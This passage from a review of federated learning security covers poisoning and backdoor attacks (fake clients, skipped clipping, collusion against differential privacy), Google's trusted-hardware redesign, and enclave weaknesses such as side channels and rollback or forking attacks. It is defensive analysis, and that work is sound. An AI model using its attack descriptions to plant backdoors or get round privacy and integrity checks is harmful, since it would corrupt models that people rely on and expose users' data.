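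A proof that an update's length is within the limit gives the operator the same protection as clipping visible updates, and backdoors on rare inputs and Neurotoxin both survived clipping. It also doesn't show that the client trained on real data, or that it trained at all. An attacker with ten fake clients can submit ten valid proofs and have ten times the influence of one client.

EIFFeL's wider choice of tests helps somewhat. A server could require each hidden update to point in roughly the same direction as the server's own clean update, which would block an attack that reverses training. However, the update (1, 1) is only 45 degrees from (1, 0), so it would pass any lenient version of this test, and a strict version would exclude honest clients with unusual data.

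### Differential privacy limits poisoning too

Even a sum can reveal something about one client, especially if the server compares rounds. Differential privacy limits this by making the result almost as likely without that client as with it. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two groups of clients that differ only in whether one particular client is present. Training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

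$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S],$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee.

The same three clients show how clipping and noise achieve this. With a limit of 10, the clients holding 3, 5 and 100 contribute 3 + 5 + 10 = 18, and without the third client the total is 8. If the server adds Laplace noise with a scale of 10, the probability of an error falls by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$ for each additional 10 units. Any noisy total is then at most 2.7 times as likely with the third client as without it, so $\varepsilon$ is 1. Clipping is essential because an unclipped 100 would raise this factor from $e$ to $e^{10}$. The guarantee also has to cover all of training, and ten rounds with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each add up to $\varepsilon = 1$.

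The definition also limits the influence of malicious clients. Let $S$ be the set of models that contain a certain backdoor, and suppose that training without the attacker would produce one by chance 0.1% of the time. With one malicious client and $\varepsilon = 1$, the probability is at most 0.27%. This bound holds whatever the client sends, even if the backdoor is on inputs that no honest client has. Robust aggregation rules can't guarantee this.

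The guarantee weakens quickly when clients collude. Removing $k$ malicious clients one at a time changes the probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each step, so the total factor is up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$:

| Malicious clients, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Largest possible factor | Limit on a probability of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 10 | 22,026 | None |

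With ten malicious clients, the formula's upper limit on the probability is above 100%, so it rules nothing out, though an actual attack may achieve much less. The limit depends on the number of malicious clients, not their share of the federation, so ten phones out of a million are enough to make it uninformative. An attacker could probably register that many fakes.

Many systems use a looser definition that adds a small constant $\delta$ (unrelated to the compromised fraction) to the right-hand side. Collusion increases this constant too. At $\varepsilon = 1$, ten colluding clients raise a $\delta$ of one in a million to about 1.3%.

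An operator can reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, which brings the factor for ten clients back to 2.7 but requires ten times as much noise. In the example, the noise on the sum would have a scale of 100. Spread over 1,000 clients, that is 0.1 per client, which training may tolerate, but over ten hospitals it is 10 per client, as large as the biggest update the server allows. Small federations therefore can't get much protection this way. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found that lighter noise can still weaken a backdoor, but the operator then has to rely on experiments rather than a useful guarantee.

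If the server clips the updates and adds the noise, it has to see each update, which secure aggregation prevents. Clients can instead clip their own updates and each add a small part of the noise. For example, if 100 clients each add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10.

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) presents an attack on this arrangement. A dishonest server groups its target with fake clients that add no noise. If 99 of the 100 clients are fake, the server can subtract their known updates, leaving the target's update protected only by its own noise, a tenth of the intended amount.

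A malicious client can also skip its clipping. Leaving out its noise barely affects the total, but sending an unclipped update removes the limit on poisoning. A federation that combines secure aggregation with differential privacy therefore still needs proofs that updates are bounded to protect it from its own clients.

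## Deployed systems: phones, hospitals and banks

Operators of deployed federated learning systems have adopted privacy protections much more readily than defences against poisoning. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities and found that all offer some privacy protection, usually differential privacy, but only three include a robust aggregation rule such as Krum or Bulyan. They attribute the gap to the cost and complexity of robust rules. A platform's features don't show which ones its users switch on, but Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, reported that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule applications used in practice. Their examples include Google, Apple and the Chinese bank WeBank.

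| System | Stage | How it combines updates | Known checks on clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's keyboard, original system | In use | Federated Averaging, later with differential privacy | Android attestation of device and app |
| Apple's speech and keyboard models | In use | Averaging with differential privacy | Unclear, because the code is closed |
| WeBank's credit-risk models | In use | Plain averaging | No robust rule in its platform, FATE |
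| Hospital federations on OpenFL | Varies | Depends on the federation | Secure enclaves can prove which code ran |
| Fraud detection across banks | Proof of concept | Federated Averaging | None; the test assumed honest banks |

### Phones

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented deployment. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, the system behind it had trained on tens of millions of phones by 2019, with a few hundred taking part in a typical round. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists the system's uses, including next-word prediction and emoji suggestions in Gboard, text selection on Android, and suggested replies in Google's Messages app.

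Google wanted people to take part in federated learning anonymously, which ruled out user accounts. Its system instead relies on Android's attestation, which checks that a phone is genuine but not who is using it. A content farm with many genuine phones would pass this check. Google's designers identified that threat in 2019 and left it outside the scope of their system.

By 2024 Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models trained with differential privacy. These models no longer depend on plain averaging, because differential privacy requires a limit on each phone's contribution, which also limits the effect of a poisoned update. Under secure aggregation, however, only attestation stops a hijacked phone from skipping the clipping that enforces this limit.

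The formal guarantee is much stronger for some models than for others. Daly, Eichner and colleagues report $\varepsilon$ values from 0.994 to 13.69, with a $\delta$ of one in ten billion. At the lowest $\varepsilon$, one malicious phone can make a given backdoor at most 2.7 times as likely. At the highest, the factor is about 880,000, which rules out almost nothing. Google chose these values to protect privacy, and a value that is acceptable for privacy may be too high to limit poisoning usefully.

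Apple uses federated learning for personalised speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) says that Apple encrypts updates with keys that last for one round, then combines the updates in memory with differential privacy. Apple has released neither the phone's code nor the server's, so outsiders can't confirm how it screens devices.

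### Hospitals and banks

Hospital federations are harder to describe as a group because each consortium chooses its own software and rules. Some exist mainly for research. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 research challenge on outlining tumours in medical scans. It also mentions Intel's OpenFL, whose enclave attestation is the strictest client check in the table.

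The most detailed recent study for banks, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026), used synthetic data. The team included staff from J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York and Royal Bank of Canada. They simulated five banks with 200,000 transactions each, of which 0.5% to 0.6% were fraudulent, and gave each bank a different mix of fraud types. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

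Banks that trained alone averaged 0.643. Federated Averaging raised this to 0.903, close to the 0.925 that central training on the pooled data reached. Most of the gain came from types of fraud that a bank had never seen. Some banks scored above 0.94 on a type missing from their own training data.

That result is a good argument for federating, but it also suggests a problem with robust aggregation, because Krum or the median might discard the update from the only bank that has seen a certain fraud. Roth and colleagues used plain averaging, assumed every bank was honest and did not test poisoning.

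They suggest adding secure aggregation to address the assumption of honesty, but this would hide a dishonest bank's update from the server. Their version of differential privacy doesn't solve the problem either. It limits the influence of one transaction, whereas a malicious bank has 200,000, and it relies on each bank to add the noise itself. It also lowered the F1 score after 100 rounds from 0.920 to 0.879 at $\varepsilon = 10$ and to 0.791 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

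Fraud detection also attracts attackers who don't need to break into a bank. As customers, they can make transactions that train the model to treat a certain pattern as normal. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data doesn't include fraudsters who adapt.

### No public case of poisoning

There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning a deployed federated model. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because an operator would have trouble noticing one. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) makes this point about medical federations, whose developers can't inspect the training data for signs of an attack.

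Google's original system also left investigators little to examine, because the server combined updates in memory and wrote nothing to permanent storage until it had finished. This protects phone owners because there is no log of individual updates to steal, but it also prevents anyone from going back to look for a bad one. Google did monitor its phones' errors, timing and drop-outs, which revealed faults such as phones that trained when they shouldn't have. But a poisoned update that arrives on time looks normal by all these measures.

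Even an attack that lowers a model's overall accuracy could go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that should reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% because of an attack. The operator has never seen the model reach 85% and may assume that the lower figure is the best the data allow. A backdoor is even harder to notice, and a company that found one might prefer not to disclose it.

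The lack of public reports of poisoning is some evidence against crude attacks that users would notice, but hardly any against subtle ones. Suppose there are 20 deployed systems, each with a 20% chance of having been poisoned, and any given poisoning has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of no public reports is then $(1 - 0.2 \times 0.05)^{20}$, or about 82%. If half of all poisonings became public, it would be about 12%.

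### A simulation set to production conditions

The best substitute for missing field evidence is a simulation with realistic settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, simulated attacks on general accuracy. They objected that earlier papers assumed attackers controlled up to 25% of clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion at their estimate of $25 for a cheap device. They argue that an attacker with so many phones could make more money by stealing bank logins or faking clicks on advertisements.

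They consider two kinds of attacker realistic for phones. A data poisoner corrupts the examples on up to 0.1% of clients, without seeing the model. A model poisoner takes over up to 0.01% of clients and sends false updates whenever the server selects one. These percentages are informed guesses based on surveys and discussions among experts.

The team divided FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, among 34,000 clients and selected 50 per round. It divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000, and selected 25 per round for each. The data poisoner flipped labels and added noisy copies of its data, because more false examples produce a longer update. The model poisoner trained the shared model to increase its error, then enlarged the update as far as the aggregation rule allowed. Under plain averaging, it could multiply the update by as much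 as $10^{20}$.

With plain averaging, the paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison data | 0.01% of clients poison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning on phones is highly robust even with plain averaging, contrary to the common belief that a single bad client can wreck it. The figures support this fairly well for data poisoning, but for model poisoning they support it less than they appear to.

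The first reason is that plain averaging withstood attacks mainly because the server rarely picked an attacker. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, an attacker is selected in about one round in 200. Daly, Xiao and colleagues report 6,500 phones per round for recent Gboard models. At that size and the same compromise rate, about 48% of rounds would include an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that one malicious update is enough to stop all further learning under plain averaging, so such a model would probably fail within the first few rounds. Google's clipping, not the averaging itself, prevents this.

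The scoring also makes the model look better than it is. The team recorded the highest accuracy it reached in any round, so a model that an attacker destroys in round 400 is still scored on its best result up to round 399. An operator could get that accuracy only by saving earlier versions and noticing the damage in time.

Some of the numbers are also doubtful. For FEMNIST, the results section reports a loss of about 2 points from model poisoning instead of 10, and about 5 from data poisoning instead of 2. For CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, and it is unclear how the team simulated that.

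### Cheap limits and expensive rules

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested them with 1% of clients compromised, which is ten times their realistic limit for data poisoners and 100 times their limit for model poisoners. In most settings, both kinds of attack lowered accuracy by less than one point under norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. The researchers also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. These attacks had no effect on Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean and lowered accuracy by less than 5 points under norm-bounding. Since norm-bounding takes hardly more computation than averaging, the researchers see little need for more elaborate defences on phones.

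Capping each client's data also worked well against data poisoning. In the main tests on FEMNIST, each data poisoner trained on 20,000 false examples, compared with about 20 examples for an honest client. When the team limited poisoners to 100 times the average client's data, the attack had almost no effect on FEMNIST or CIFAR-10, even with plain averaging and 1% of clients compromised. The phone's own software can enforce this cap against data poisoners, but not against model poisoners.

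The team also measured how much accuracy each rule costs when nobody attacks, using CIFAR-10 and 1,000 honest clients whose data differed:

| Rule | Accuracy with no attacker |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging, norm-bounding, trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| DnC | 86.1% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Ensemble FL (certified) | 74.2% |
| CRFL (certified) | 64.1% |
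| Krum | 46.9% |

An operator who switched from averaging to Krum would lose almost 40 points, whether or not anyone attacked, to prevent an attack that would take away less than 4 by the paper's estimate. This probably explains the choices in real systems better than ignorance of the research does. But it doesn't justify plain averaging, because norm-bounding and the trimmed mean lost nothing.

### What the simulation leaves out

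Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks on general accuracy, which they chose because these affect every user and can stay hidden for a long time. But backdoors typically need fewer clients, and some survive clipping. An operator who worries about a keyboard suggesting one particular false phrase therefore can't rely on the paper's "highly robust" finding.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator already keeps out fake clients. They say that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the company should fix its attestation before it deploys federated learning. That is sensible advice, but their conclusion depends on a defence that they did not test.

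Hijacking phones may also cost less than one would expect from the percentages. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. For an app with ten million users, it is 1,000 phones, or $25,000. The attacker would also need engineers to take over the phones and keep up with changes to the app, but the paper mentions that attackers can pay for access to a network of phones someone else has already infected. A government or a large competitor could afford any of these costs.

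A data poisoner may also be able to do more harm than label flipping does. Farhadkhani and colleagues' equivalence theorem shows that, in one type of federated learning, carefully invented data can do as much harm as forged updates.

For hospitals and banks, the team simulated 50 institutions whose customers or patients supplied false data. The false data had no effect, even with plain averaging. The team did not simulate a dishonest institution. It argued that contracts and professional IT staff make one unlikely, and that most breaches are too short for an attack that has to continue throughout training. The argument about short breaches is weaker for backdoors, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted one with a single client in a single round.

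### Google's system of 2026

Google has since redesigned its system, so some of these arguments no longer apply to its keyboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues described the new system in September 2026, when it was already in production, and Google Research announced it in a post of the same title on October 2. Instead of training the model themselves, phones now upload encrypted examples, which Google uses to train the model in its data centres, inside trusted execution environments built on AMD and Intel chips.

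Eichner and colleagues had published the basic design in 2024. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, then described a version that Google used for statistics, for example to find out which topics come up in transcripts from its Recorder app. The version for training works as follows:

1. An engineer writes a training program. Google puts the program into an access policy, together with fingerprints of the software that will run it, and publishes the policy in a public log.
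2. A phone downloads an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in trusted hardware. The phone checks that the log contains both the key service's software and the access policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
4. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the program. The key service checks which software the hardware is running and hands over the decryption keys only if it matches the policy.
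5. The program trains for thousands of rounds on the decrypted examples, with differential privacy, and never has to contact the phones again.
6. Google receives only what the program releases, such as a noisy copy of the model. The keys expire after a set period, for example 30 days.

Restarts after a crash have to be limited, because if Google could rerun a round many times with fresh noise, it could average the results and cancel most of the noise. A hundred reruns would reduce the noise to a tenth. The key service therefore records the latest release and blocks restarts from any earlier point. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier.

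The new system reaches many more phones. In the old one, a Japanese keyboard model trained for 38 days, and 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. Another 20.5 million received no work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. In the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Phones do much less work to prepare an upload than to train a model, so interruptions are rare. Both models trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions each, or 19.5 million in total. The average contributing phone therefore took part 2.3 times in the old system and 1.1 times in the new one.

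Fewer repeats per phone also mean that less noise gives the same privacy. Google compared an English model from the new system with the one in production in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model's privacy budget was about a third as large (0.215 instead of 0.641, measured in zCDP), and it trained in three weeks instead of two months. People typed equally fast with both models and corrected their suggestions about equally often. Such a test would probably catch an attack that made the keyboard worse in general, but not a backdoor that few people trigger.

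So far Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters. The language models in the fine-tuning experiments were about 700 times that size. Models much larger than 10 million parameters may need graphics processors inside the trusted hardware.

### Central checks become possible again

In the new system, raw data leaves the phone. The system is therefore not federated learning under the definition that Google's researchers helped write in 2019, which says a client's raw data is "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". It does fit the definition that Daly, Eichner and colleagues proposed in 2024, under which clients must control which programs can use their data, wherever those programs run. The system protects everyone's examples with encryption, but it keeps them in a central store, which the original design avoided.

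The paper doesn't discuss it, but the change has a clear benefit against poisoning. The published program computes every update itself, so an attacker who hijacks a phone can no longer send a forged update and can only upload false examples. This reduces model poisoning to data poisoning without relying on trusted software on the phone.

It also makes central checks on the data possible in principle. Inside the trusted hardware, a program could remove a message that appears on 500 phones, compare one phone's examples with another's, or apply a robust rule to each phone's update, all without showing Google any of the data. Ordinary federations can't make such comparisons, as the European regulators' 2025 briefing pointed out. Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe no such checks, and there are two obstacles to adding them.

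One weakness is that the program is public, so an attacker can read the filter and design examples that pass it. Google can load a private filter when the program runs, as long as the filter treats each user's data separately. Any filtering that compares users would have to be in the public part of the program.

The other obstacle is that comparing users makes differential privacy harder to prove. Suppose the program deletes any message that appears on more than 100 phones. If exactly 100 phones have the same message and one more uploads it, the program deletes all 101 copies. That one phone has changed how the program treats 100 others, and a limit on its own update doesn't cover this effect. Cheu and colleagues plan to forbid this kind of influence in any processing their statistics system does before the private aggregation step.

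The guarantees in Google's papers concern privacy. Differential privacy also limits poisoning, but only loosely. By a standard conversion, and with the same $\delta$ as Google's earlier models, the new system's zCDP of 0.215 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7. One malicious phone could then make a backdoor up to about 100 times as likely, compared with about 4,100 times for the previous production model. For two phones working together, the new system's limit is above 17,000 times.

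Fake phones are also a problem. Cheu and colleagues state that their system does not stop anyone from submitting fake inputs. Differential privacy protects honest users even if everyone else is fake, but it doesn't stop fake users from influencing the result. Other designs with trusted hardware have the same gap. Mondal, More and colleagues (2021) say in *FLATEE* that their design can handle malicious participants but has only a preliminary approach to poisoned data.

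### Weaknesses of trusted hardware

The system now depends on the chips, and Cheu and colleagues assume that their manufacturer does not collude with Google. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) cites attacks on older hardware that leaked data and others that let an intruder run arbitrary code inside the protected area. Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that current chips also have known limitations.

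The hardest problem is side channels, which reveal data through the way a computation behaves. Encryption hides a message's content but not its length, and if longer messages take longer to process, someone can also estimate the length from the processing time. A program's pattern of memory reads can also reveal something about the data. Cheu and colleagues list message length, processing time and memory access as unsolved side channels in their system.

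Eichner and colleagues did not design the first version of their system to protect against side channels, flaws in the processor, or attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, such as listening to the signals between its chips. They argue that physical attacks take great skill and have no known remedy. But the system is meant to guard against the company that runs the data centre, which has the best physical access of anyone.

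Stored state is another weak point. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a rollback attack, in which a dishonest server restores an old saved state so that the hardware repeats work it has already done. In a forking attack, the server runs two copies from the same state, and neither copy has a record of the other. Either attack could produce the repeated releases that Google's key service is meant to prevent.

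Google keeps the keys and the record of releases together in the memory of several protected machines, so that wiping the record also destroys the keys. Takagi and Hasegawa object that designs of this kind can lose everything if most of the machines crash, and put a lot of complicated code inside the trusted hardware, where any bug is dangerous. They propose that a random group of phones check the server's state in every round instead. A dishonest server would then need its own phones to be chosen as the checkers, which they calculate could happen about once in 100 million attempts.

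Most of these weaknesses threaten privacy more than the quality of the model. Someone who measures timing, for example, can learn about the training data but can't change it. A leak would be worse than before, because the protected machines hold what people typed, whereas the old server received only updates. A flaw that let an intruder run code would also endanger the model, since the intruder could plant a backdoor during training while the public log still listed only the approved program.
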